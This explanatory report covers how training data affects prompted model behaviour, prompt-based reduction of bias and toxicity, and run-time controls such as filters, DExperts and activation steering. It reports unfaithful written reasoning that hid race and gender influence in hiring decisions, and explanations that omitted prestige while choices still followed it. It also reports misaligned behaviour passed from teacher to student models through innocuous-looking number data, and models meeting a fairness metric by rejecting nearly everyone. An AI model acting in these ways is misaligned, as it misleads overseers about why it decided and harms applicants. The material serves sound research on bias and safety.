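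The models were 9.7% less steerable towards the incongruous personas, and they sometimes wrote the opinion that people expect of the group instead of the one in the prompt. The Bayesian account predicts this, because the word "liberal" is evidence for documents in which the speaker opposes military spending, and that evidence conflicts with the rest of the prompt. Models post-trained with human feedback were easier to steer, especially towards opinions associated with liberals and with women, but the opinions they wrote were less varied. Liu, Diab and Fried defined "incongruous" using survey answers, not document counts, so the link to training data is plausible, but they did not measure it.

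This failure is serious for someone who uses a model to simulate survey respondents or draft characters for a novel, because the model portrays an unusual person as a typical one. A user who knows few people of the kind described may not notice.

### Training text with no visible connection to the prompt

Training text can affect a model's answer even when it resembles neither the prompt nor the answer. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) use "priming" to describe one such effect, in which training on a new text changes the model's answers to unrelated questions. This is different from priming a model by putting examples in its prompt.

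One of their 1,320 texts states that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, of polluted water and of human skin. The team measured the effect as

S = average of [p(keyword after training) / p(keyword before training)]

over openings on the same general theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, for instance, the ratio is 100. Leakage was common when the keyword had been surprising in its original text, with a probability below about one in a thousand, and slight when it hadn't been. Three presentations of a text were enough for this pattern to appear. When the team put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them, the pattern was much weaker.

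The experiment exaggerates the effect a single web page could have. The team trained on batches of eight texts, and in the main runs the new text was one of the eight in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. In real pretraining, one page is a tiny part of an enormous batch. But fine-tuning often uses small sets of text and repeats them several times.

General statements in the training data can also affect specific outputs. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) found this with an example close to the careers service's problem. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned models on 300 short profiles of teachers. In some runs, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, and in others it was the reverse. The models continued this pattern for countries they had seen no profiles from. Meinke and Evans then added general statements about some of those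 countries, such as that nearly all the teachers there are women. The models' profiles for those countries moved towards the statements and away from the pattern. The effect was small but systematic. It mostly remained when the statements used "men" and "women" while the training profiles used "male" and "female", so simple word matching doesn't explain it.

If pretraining works the same way, an encyclopedia article that says most nurses are women could slightly raise the chance that the model writes "she" in a job description for a nurse. Someone who searched only the job descriptions in the training data would miss this cause.

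### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest example from a commercial product involves rewards as well as text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed some mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the investigation. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

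The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT's settings. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy personality was a system prompt that told the model to be a playful and wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The passages OpenAI has published don't mention goblins or any other creature. A user who read them would have expected jokes but could not have predicted which ones.

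OpenAI traced the cause to how it had trained the personality. Using Codex, its coding agent, the team compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. It had the unintended effect of giving higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

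The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI describes a loop that could produce this. The reward favours playful answers, some of these contain creatures, and the model writes more of them. Developers then reuse some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, which strengthens the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

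OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the personality, but creatures still appeared in its output more often than in GPT-5.4's. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against them to the developer prompt in Codex and published a command for users who wanted the goblin references back. It gave no figures for how well the instruction worked.

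The same few sentences in the system prompt would presumably have produced fewer goblins in a model trained with a different reward. All the web pages from pretraining would not have explained the habit, so for an assistant, "training data" has to include rewards and the model's own recycled outputs.

### Whether knowing the data would be enough

OpenAI had full access to its data, rewards and usage figures, but it still needed months to find out why its models kept using the word "goblin". This habit was unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for the word. A tendency to describe nurses as caring and engineers as clever would be harder to trace because it has no single word to search for. Even with full access, OpenAI began by looking at outputs, and the first useful clue came from ChatGPT's traffic.

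A model can learn a trait that doesn't show in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a system prompt that made it favour owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain sequence of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

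They also tried this with a teacher trained to behave badly. The student picked up some of the bad behaviour, even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the data. Other language models that inspected the data could not reliably detect the trait, and putting the data in the student's prompt instead of training on it did not pass the trait on.

The effect generally required the teacher and the student to start from the same model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of this, in which two networks share a starting point and one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers apparently carry slight statistical traces that affect only a network with nearly the same weights. The need for a shared starting point limits the danger,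 but companies often train new models on the outputs of related ones.

Subliminal learning is a good objection to the idea that a user could predict a model's behaviour by reading its training data, but a weaker objection to the idea that knowing the data's source would help. A record that the numbers in the training data came from a version of the same model with a preference for owls would have revealed the trait.

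### Whether knowing the data is necessary

People rely on many things they don't understand because they have seen them work often enough. A developer can treat a prompt the same way. Suppose the careers service collects 300 realistic requests at random, runs its prompt on each, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the service can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. It needs no theory of document types to say this. Testing would also have exposed the rival in the worked example. If 59% of the descriptions of nurses contain "he" or "she", a dozen of them will almost certainly reveal the problem, and the service can try other samples until it goes away.

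This refutes the strong form of the claim. A prompt can be reliable for someone who knows nothing about the training data, as long as the requests are like the ones they have tested. But it is hard to know which requests are alike. Three hundred descriptions of pilots, cooks and teachers would all have passed, and the careers service would have had no reason to expect trouble with nurses. Tests also find only the faults that somebody thought to count, and a service counting pronouns would not have counted mentions of goblins. The service also has to repeat its tests when the provider replaces the model.

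Knowing the training data would help with the first two of these problems, because it would suggest which jobs to test and which faults to look for. The service would still have to run the tests.

### What outsiders can find out

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. In the European Commission's template, which covers every stage of training, companies list the main public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether they trained on their users' data and which other models produced any synthetic text. They report the amount of text only in very broad bands, one of which runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens.

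A careers service could learn from such a summary that a model was trained on a particular jobs website, but not how that website describes nurses or how much weight its text had in training. The template covers data, so it would not include a reward like the one for the Nerdy personality. The entry on synthetic text may be more useful than it looks, given what Cloud and colleagues found about models trained on the outputs of related models.

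Models with open data allow much closer study, but few exist. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) names OLMo and Pythia as the only ones its authors knew of with fully open, indexed pretraining data. An index lets a researcher look up how often any phrase occurs. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds.

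The institute warns that a match between an answer and a training document doesn't prove the document caused the answer. The tool also misses anything the model has paraphrased, and it would find no source for a habit the model learned from a reward. It provides no direct evidence about a commercial model whose training data is private.

Open data can still help the user of a private model, since most developers draw on much of the same public web. The careers service could search an open collection for descriptions of nurses, midwives and secretaries and compare them with descriptions of pilots. It wouldn't learn the priors of the model it rents, but it might well discover the rival type, and it would know to include midwives in its tests.

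## How well prompts reduce biased and toxic outputs

The first experiments that used prompts to reduce toxic and biased text mostly succeeded. When later experiments changed the task, the model or the wording, some of the gains shrank or disappeared.

### Early successes, 2020 to 2023

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) became a standard test of toxicity. The team collected 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, had models continue each one 25 times, and scored the continuations with the Perspective API classifier. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of the harmless openings.

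Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) used a prompt to reduce this toxicity in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. Their prompt announced that the text to come was rude or disrespectful. To a base model, such a sentence is evidence of a toxic document, so it makes toxic words more likely. The method computes each word's probability with and without the announcement, and then suppresses the words that the announcement favoured. If w is a word and x is the text so far, let

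Δ = p(w | x) − p(w | announcement, x)

When Δ is negative, the method multiplies p(w | x) by e^(λΔ), where λ sets the strength. It leaves other words alone, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the announcement raises an insult's probability from 0.02 to 0.06, so Δ is −0.04. With λ at 50, the method multiplies the original 0.02 by e⁻², or about 0.14, which gives about 0.003 before rescaling.

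On about 1,200 openings especially likely to lead to toxic text, the share of toxic continuations from GPT-2 XL fell from 61% to 46% at a mild setting and to 30% at a strong one. The strong setting also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The method requires access to the model's probabilities at every step, so customers who can only send text and read the reply can't use it.

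By 2023, a plain instruction could make a large model's answers less biased. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic models with up to 175 billion weights. One test was BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. For many of the questions, the text doesn't give the answer, so a model that names one of the people is guessing. Asking the largest model to avoid stereotypes and to reason before answering cut its bias score by 84%. The team found this ability only in models with at least 22 billion weights.

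In another of their experiments, the model decided whether to admit students to a law course. Without any instruction, it favoured white students over Black ones by 3 percentage points. With the instruction and the reasoning, it favoured Black students by 7 points.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied only the person's age, gender and race. They measured discrimination as the change in the log odds of a "yes". A score of 0.5 would mean that a 50% chance of approval rose to 62%. Without any intervention, Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. Some instructions, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal, brought most scores close to zero. The decisions still correlated strongly with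 the original ones, which suggests the model was still distinguishing between good and bad cases.

### Hiring prompts with realistic details

The cases in that study were about a paragraph long, while an employer's prompt would contain much more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias instructions still worked when they added some of the missing details. Their models screened real résumés from information technology, with names changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles.

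In the simple version of the task, the four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 with particular instructions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white candidates or women over men.

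Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A developer who tested the prompt without that limit would have approved it and then seen it fail when the company became more selective.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

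Removing the talk of diversity from Meta's description made little difference, though Karvonen and Marks had suspected that it explained the direction of the gaps. The anti-bias instructions may have contributed to that direction, since the instruction in the law-course experiment reversed the gap there. The study can't show whether they did, because the realistic prompts always included an anti-bias instruction. For the same reason, the 12 points measure the bias that remained under the instructions, and the gap might have been larger or smaller without them.

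Removing the applicants' names would not solve the problem. The models also favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over those who mentioned Georgetown or Emory. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found that models could identify the suggested ethnicity and gender with high accuracy from the languages, hobbies and volunteering on anonymised résumés written for jobs in Singapore. Across 18 models, résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men fared better. An employer therefore can't assume that a bias will have the same direction in another country, or correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

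Karvonen and Marks kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all their tests of the four open models by editing the activations that represent race and gender. But the tests left out much of real hiring, including detailed job descriptions, and compared only two races and two genders.

### Treating everyone equally by rejecting everyone

A fairness prompt can also reduce a bias score by making the model useless. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had two small models decide on invented applicants to universities and jobs. Each applicant's profile appeared with Asian, Black, Latino and white names. The bias score is

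100 × the average over profiles of σ(D_Asian, D_Black, D_Latino, D_White)

where D is 1 if the model accepts the profile under that name and 0 if it rejects it, and σ is the standard deviation. Accepting a profile under two of the names and rejecting it under the other two gives 50, the maximum. Accepting it under all four names gives zero, and so does rejecting it under all four.

Google's Gemma 2B Instruct favoured white and Asian applicants. The table shows what happened when Nguyen and Tan added a sentence about fairness to the prompt. Its acceptance rates are calculated from the changes they report.

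| Added sentence | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30% | 20.3 | 44% |
| The same, adding that it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% | 20.6 | 28% |
| It is very important that demographics have no influence | 5.5 | 4% | 0 | 0% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

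The first two instructions made Gemma more biased and more likely to reject people. The last two nearly or completely removed the bias, but only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. Llama 3.2 3B, which favoured Asian and Latino applicants in hiring, mostly had the opposite problem. "Do not discriminate" cut its hiring bias from 26.8 to 1.8 but also raised its acceptance rate by 30 percentage points, so that it accepted nearly everyone. The bias score alone would make that prompt look much more successful than it was.

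These models have far fewer than the 22 billion weights at which Ganguli's team first saw instructions work, so their failures are weak evidence about current commercial assistants. The problem with the measure applies to models of any size. If the careers service counted only stereotypes, a prompt that reduced every job description to its title would score best.

### A smaller bias with the same pattern

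A bias can shrink a great deal and still affect the same groups in the same direction. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured gender bias with WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to say which occupation the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

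They measured bias first from the probabilities the models gave to each possible continuation, and then from the answers to an ordinary multiple-choice prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four main models.

A high correlation shows that the model still leans the same way for the same occupations, but not how far it leans. Suppose a model leans male by 60 points for carpenters and 10 for cooks, and female by 50 for nurses (these numbers are invented). The average size of the lean is 40 points. If a prompt halves each lean, the average falls to 20, but the correlation between the old and new numbers is exactly 1.

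The average bias of Llama 3 70B fell from 22.0% to 9.9% between the two measurements, while that of Falcon 40B fell only from 29.5% to 28.2%. Neither prompt included an instruction to be fair, so these changes come from posing the task differently.

Sivakumar and colleagues tested fairness prompts separately. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3 8B. The last column shows how closely the remaining bias matched the pattern in the model's original probabilities.

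| Method | Average bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Fairness instruction | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Asking the model to revise its answer | 29.6% | 0.97 |
| Fair-minded role, then reflection | 28.6% | 0.96 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the real terms | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Claim that "all" workers defy the stereotype | 18.1% | −0.62 |
| Claim that "most" workers defy the stereotype | 9.3% | −0.47 |

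General appeals to fairness hardly helped. The placeholder method worked much better, probably because it made the model interpret the sentence before it was given the stereotyped words, but it lowered average accuracy on the clear sentences from 95% to 90%. In the other three models, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95 with this method, so it changed the pattern much less.

The last two rows added false claims, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The negative correlations mean that the gender associations of many occupations reversed. In sentences with a clear answer, the word "all" raised the bias from 7.3% to 15.0%, whereas "most" reduced it to 3.3%. Adding an irrelevant statement, such as that all people are alive, had little effect, so the changes must have come from the content of the claims.

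Priming the model with examples also reduced the bias without removing its pattern. A hundred examples that contradicted stereotypes, chosen mostly from the occupations with the strongest bias, lowered the average bias to 15.1%, but the correlation with the original pattern was still at least 0.90.

### Grading, pay and prestige

Several papers from 2026 tested fairness instructions on other decisions, though some used older models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) built on a 2024 master's thesis and tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most offered women lower pay. Adding a company statement on diversity and fairness to the prompt did not reliably reduce these gaps, nor did asking for reasons. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to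 hire anyone.

This paper measures bias as 1 − p, where p is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large by chance if gender made no difference. With enough résumés, even a tiny gap can score close to 1. The results therefore show how often a prompt made a gap harder to detect, not how much it shrank the gap.

Language models that grade student work can penalise writing style even when told not to. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) rewrote correct answers in informal English, with grammar mistakes, or with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two models of about 70 billion weights not to penalise any of this. On a ten-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B still took an average of 1.9 points off informal essays and 1.35 off essays with non-native phrasing. Programming answers lost almost nothing. Jadhav and colleagues did not run the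 test without the instruction, so the instruction may have prevented a larger penalty.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) compared results with and without an instruction. Eight models each chose one of ten computer-science papers in answer to a research question. The researchers then swapped details such as authors, venues and citation counts between high- and low-prestige papers, left the titles and abstracts in place, and counted how often the choice changed.

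With a neutral prompt, the choice changed 44.2% of the time. A strong instruction to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only the abstract reduced this to 31.4%. A milder instruction not to consider fame, institution, h-index or citation counts reduced it only to 41.9%.

The milder instruction had the opposite effect on the three most advanced models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, raising their rate of changed choices from about 25% to 29%. The rise was statistically significant only for the three together, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. The milder instruction's list of things to ignore omitted the venue, which had the strongest influence in the team's pilot test. Perhaps naming other signs of prestige drew the models' attention to prestige without telling them to ignore the venue.

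After the swap, only 40.9% of the changed choices were towards a paper with more prestigious details, so a change doesn't always mean that the model followed prestige. The models also ran with their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, so a few choices might have changed without the swap. In a second test, which inflated the credentials of a single paper, 68.2% of the changes were towards higher prestige. The strong instruction only reduced the rate of changed choices in that test from 21.8% to 21.0%.

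The models' explanations improved more than their choices did. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% with the neutral prompt to 7.6% with the strong instruction. Someone who checked only the explanations would have greatly overestimated how well the instruction worked.

### Asking the model to reason or revise

Prompts work best when they give the model something more specific to do than be fair. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four such methods on seven models. It used BBQ questions whose text doesn't contain the answer and five-turn conversations designed to draw out bias. One prompt warned the model about a type of bias, and another asked it to think step by step about how to avoid a biased answer. The table gives the percentage of replies that counted as free of bias.

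| Model | BBQ: no method | Warning | Reasoning | Conversations: no method | Warning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 52.6 | 82.8 | 76.8 | 89.2 | 94.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 92.7 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 46.7 | 87.2 | 58.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.9 | 56.5 | 92.5 | 66.3 | 93.6 | 97.9 |

The reasoning prompt did best in most cases. A third method, in which the model first rewrites the user's question to remove bias, did well on the short BBQ questions but much worse in long conversations, where rewriting sometimes changed the question's meaning. In those conversations, the warning did nearly as well as the reasoning prompt, and it takes less compute because the answer stays short.

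BBQ counts an answer as unbiased if the model either declines to choose between the two people in the prompt or chooses against the stereotype. A model that picked one of the two at random would therefore score 50%, which is close to what most of the models scored without help. Much of the gain may come from models learning to reply that the text doesn't give the answer. That is the correct reply to these questions, but a model that always chose against the stereotype would score just as high, so the scores can't detect the kind of overcorrection seen in the law-course experiment.

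Revising a finished answer has more mixed results. Asking Llama 3 8B to revise its answers slightly increased its bias in the WinoBias tests. In *Debias It Yourself* (September 2026), Raj, Mansouri and colleagues gave the model a procedure to follow. They adapted five exercises that psychologists have used to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model checks its answer for a stereotype, considers why the stereotype may be wrong, and replaces it with a neutral or evidence-based statement.

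Raj and colleagues compared their methods with eleven earlier ones on five bias tests. Guided revision alone had the best average rank on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B, while guided revision combined with fine-tuning was best on Llama-3.1-8B. They report an average bias as low as 2% along with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests, so the model remained useful. The five exercises produced similar results, which suggests that the choice of exercise matters less than having a specific procedure to follow.

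An average rank shows which method did better but not by how much. The lead over the earlier methods was also smaller on the 70B model. Revision requires the model to write a second answer, which takes more compute and time.

### Toxicity after the first assistants

When Ouyang's team introduced InstructGPT in 2022, it tested how prompts affected toxicity, using the text openings in *RealToxicityPrompts*. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Training the model to follow instructions had made prompts more effective at both reducing and increasing toxicity.

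A system prompt can make a model's output toxic without containing any request for toxic text. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the roles of various well-known people. Some roles, including that of the boxer Muhammad Ali, made its output much more toxic, by up to six times. In 2025, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions that contained no request for hatred either.

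More recent results on toxicity are good but measure it less directly. The conversation scores in *BiasFreeBench* cover toxicity as well as bias, since two of the three automatic judges were general safety classifiers. With a warning in the prompt, all seven models scored at least 89%. The "safety monitor" role that Hu and colleagues tested in 2026 made models refuse harmful requests more often. But a refusal isn't always an improvement, and neither result measures how often a prompt prevents toxic text in an ordinary conversation.

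A prompt that works in English may also work less well in other languages. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the original test to 17 languages and found more toxicity in languages with less training data. Developers would need to test a prompt in each language their users write in.

### Side effects of fairness prompts

Reducing one bias can make another worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four bias-reduction methods to ten models with up to 7 billion weights. They aimed each method at one kind of stereotype, such as gender, and also measured stereotypes about race, religion and profession. Bias often increased in the areas they hadn't targeted, and the models sometimes became less coherent. Only one of the four methods was a prompt, and the others changed activations or weights, so the combined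 results don't show that prompts in particular cause the problem. The careers service still has good reason to check how a prompt about gender affects its descriptions of older or disabled workers.

Methods that suppress stereotypes can also suppress accurate knowledge about groups. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, built a Japanese test that uses the same kind of question to measure social bias and knowledge of Japanese customs. Debiasing methods lowered accuracy on the customs questions by as much as 75%. A model that avoids generalising about people may also refuse to answer questions about a country's funeral customs.

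Some questions require different answers for different groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. It reports that existing methods for reducing bias may make models worse at recognising such differences. An instruction to ignore gender is appropriate for a hiring decision, but in a general assistant's system prompt it could lead to false answers about law or medicine.

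### Where prompts have been shown to help

Prompts have worked best on questions where the model can decline to guess, such as those in BBQ. Decisions between applicants are harder because the model has to choose somebody, and no single reply shows whether the choice was fair. Prompts did work on the short cases in the 2023 study of decisions, but the results for hiring suggest that developers shouldn't rely on that success until they have tested the full prompt with names swapped.

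Prompts generally work better on larger models, as Xu and colleagues found in tests of five sizes of Qwen2.5. But the threshold of 22 billion weights from 2023 no longer holds, since the reasoning prompt also helped models with 7 or 8 billion, probably because of better post-training. Even with better post-training, a prompt may not help an advanced model, as the milder instruction about prestige showed.

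The prompts that worked best gave the model a way to reach a fair answer. It had to reason about possible bias, follow a fixed procedure for revising its answer, or solve the problem with neutral terms first. Telling the model to ignore certain information seems to work better when the prompt also specifies what to use instead, as the strong instruction did with the abstract.

None of these tests closely resembles what the careers service does. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter!* (Borchers, Gala and colleagues, 2022) comes closer, because it tested GPT-3 on writing job advertisements. Prompts that encouraged diversity didn't significantly reduce bias or make the advertisements more realistic, but fine-tuning on real advertisements with little bias could do both. Current assistants follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did, so a prompt might well work today. The careers service would still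 have to generate a few hundred descriptions with and without the prompt and compare them.

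## Controlling outputs at run time without relying on the prompt

If tests show that the model still writes too many bad descriptions when given a prompt, the careers service can intervene while the model runs. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts controls by what they act on: the input, the weights, the activations or the decoding. Controls on activations and decoding don't change the weights, and neither does a filter, which checks the text after the model has written it.

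Any customer can add a filter, because a filter needs only the text. Decoding control needs the model's score for every possible next token, and activation steering needs access to the model's internals, so in practice both are limited to people who run open models and companies that train private ones.

### Filters and their false positives

A filter scores each output and, if it fails, blocks it or has the model try again. In an earlier example, 59% of the descriptions of nurses contained "he" or "she". A few lines of code could reject those and request new ones, which would take an average of 1/0.41, or 2.4, attempts per description. No accepted description would contain either word, which a prompt can't guarantee.

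Most faults can't be found by searching for two words, so most filters use a classifier, which makes mistakes. In a made-up example, suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are toxic, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. The filter blocks 90 toxic outputs and 198 harmless ones. More than two thirds of the blocked outputs are harmless, even though the classifier is right about 98% of all outputs. A stricter standard for calling an output toxic would reduce these *false positives* but let more toxic text through.

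Having the model try again hides the false positives from the user, but they still affect what the user reads. If the filter accepts an output y with probability s(y), the chance that the user receives y is proportional to

p(y | x) · s(y)

Suppose 10% of the harmless outputs mention disability, and the filter rejects 30% of these but only 2% of the rest. After resampling, the share that mentions disability falls from 10% to about 7%, and nobody would notice the change by reading the accepted outputs one at a time.

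In 2021, Xu, Pathak and colleagues found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that models detoxified with filters and other methods became worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They attributed this to toxicity datasets that associate such language with insults. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, found the same year that detoxified models lost coverage of text about marginalised groups and of their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier when it still scored an output as toxic.

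Newer filters can have few false positives overall. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to block detailed help with dangerous weapons. They reported that the classifiers raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. But toxicity is harder to define than weapons advice, and a filter with a low average rejection rate could still reject some dialects more than others. A developer would have to compare rejection rates across dialects to find out.

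Filters also judge one output at a time, so they can't detect unequal decisions between job applicants.

### Changing the probabilities during decoding

Filters wait until the text is finished, whereas decoding control changes the choice of each word. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is a well-known method of this kind. A language model gives every possible next token a score, written z, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. DExperts adds two smaller models, an "expert" fine-tuned on harmless text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text. It then draws the next token from

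softmax(z + a(z_expert − z_anti-expert))

where a sets the strength. Suppose there are only two possible words, an insult and a neutral word, and a is 1.

| Word | Base score | Expert | Anti-expert | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 73% | 12% |
| Neutral | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 88% |

Setting a to 0.5 would lower the insult's probability only to 38%, while setting it to 2 would lower it to below 1%. Subtracting one small model from the other cancels most of what they share, including their general weaknesses, and leaves mainly the difference between harmless and toxic text. The self-debiasing method of Schick, Udupa and Schütze makes a similar comparison but uses a sentence about rudeness instead of an anti-expert.

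The difference between the two small models' scores can also be noise. If the expert scores an absurd word at −5 and the anti-expert scores it at −9, the word gains 4 points for reasons unrelated to toxicity. DExperts therefore considers only words to which the base model already gives a fairly high probability. It handles stereotypes less well, because a stereotype may be spread over a paragraph of individually harmless words. If the people who labelled the training text treated a dialect as toxic, the anti-expert will also learn to treat it as toxic.

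Later methods use the same arithmetic for more than toxicity. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Liu, Han and colleagues used a small assistant as the expert and the base model it was trained from as the anti-expert. Adding the difference between their scores to those of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 base model closed 88% of the gap between that model and its own post-trained version, across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

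Other successors search ahead by trying several continuations, scoring them with a reward and keeping the most promising. Miehling and colleagues combined one such method, DeAL, with PASTA, which makes the model pay more attention to chosen parts of the prompt, such as the instructions. On a test of truthfulness, a model with 1.5 billion weights could balance truthfulness and informativeness better with both methods than with either alone. In a separate test of PASTA, increasing attention to the instructions beyond a certain point made the model's answers worse and also made it follow the instructions less well.

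### Adding a direction, or removing one

*Activation steering* changes the numbers inside the model while it processes text. The usual recipe starts with texts that show some behaviour and similar texts that do not. The developer runs both sets through the model, records the activations h in one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean of h (with the behaviour) − mean of h (without it)

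While the model generates text, the developer replaces h with h + a·v, where a again sets the strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) built its vectors from 50 texts of each kind. Unlike a prompt, such a vector has an adjustable numerical strength and takes up no space in the context window.

*Affine editing* uses a direction differently. Let u be a direction of length one, so that h·u measures how far the activations lie along it. The edit replaces h with

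h − (h·u − b)u

which sets that component to a chosen neutral value b and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

Suppose the component for gender is 3 for one résumé and −1 for another that is otherwise identical. Steering with a shift of −2 changes these to 1 and −3, which are still 4 apart because steering shifts every text by the same amount. Affine editing with b at 1 changes both to 1, which removes the difference along u. The model may still pick up the applicant's gender from some other direction, so the edit works only as well as u captures the information.

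### Why steering vectors are unreliable

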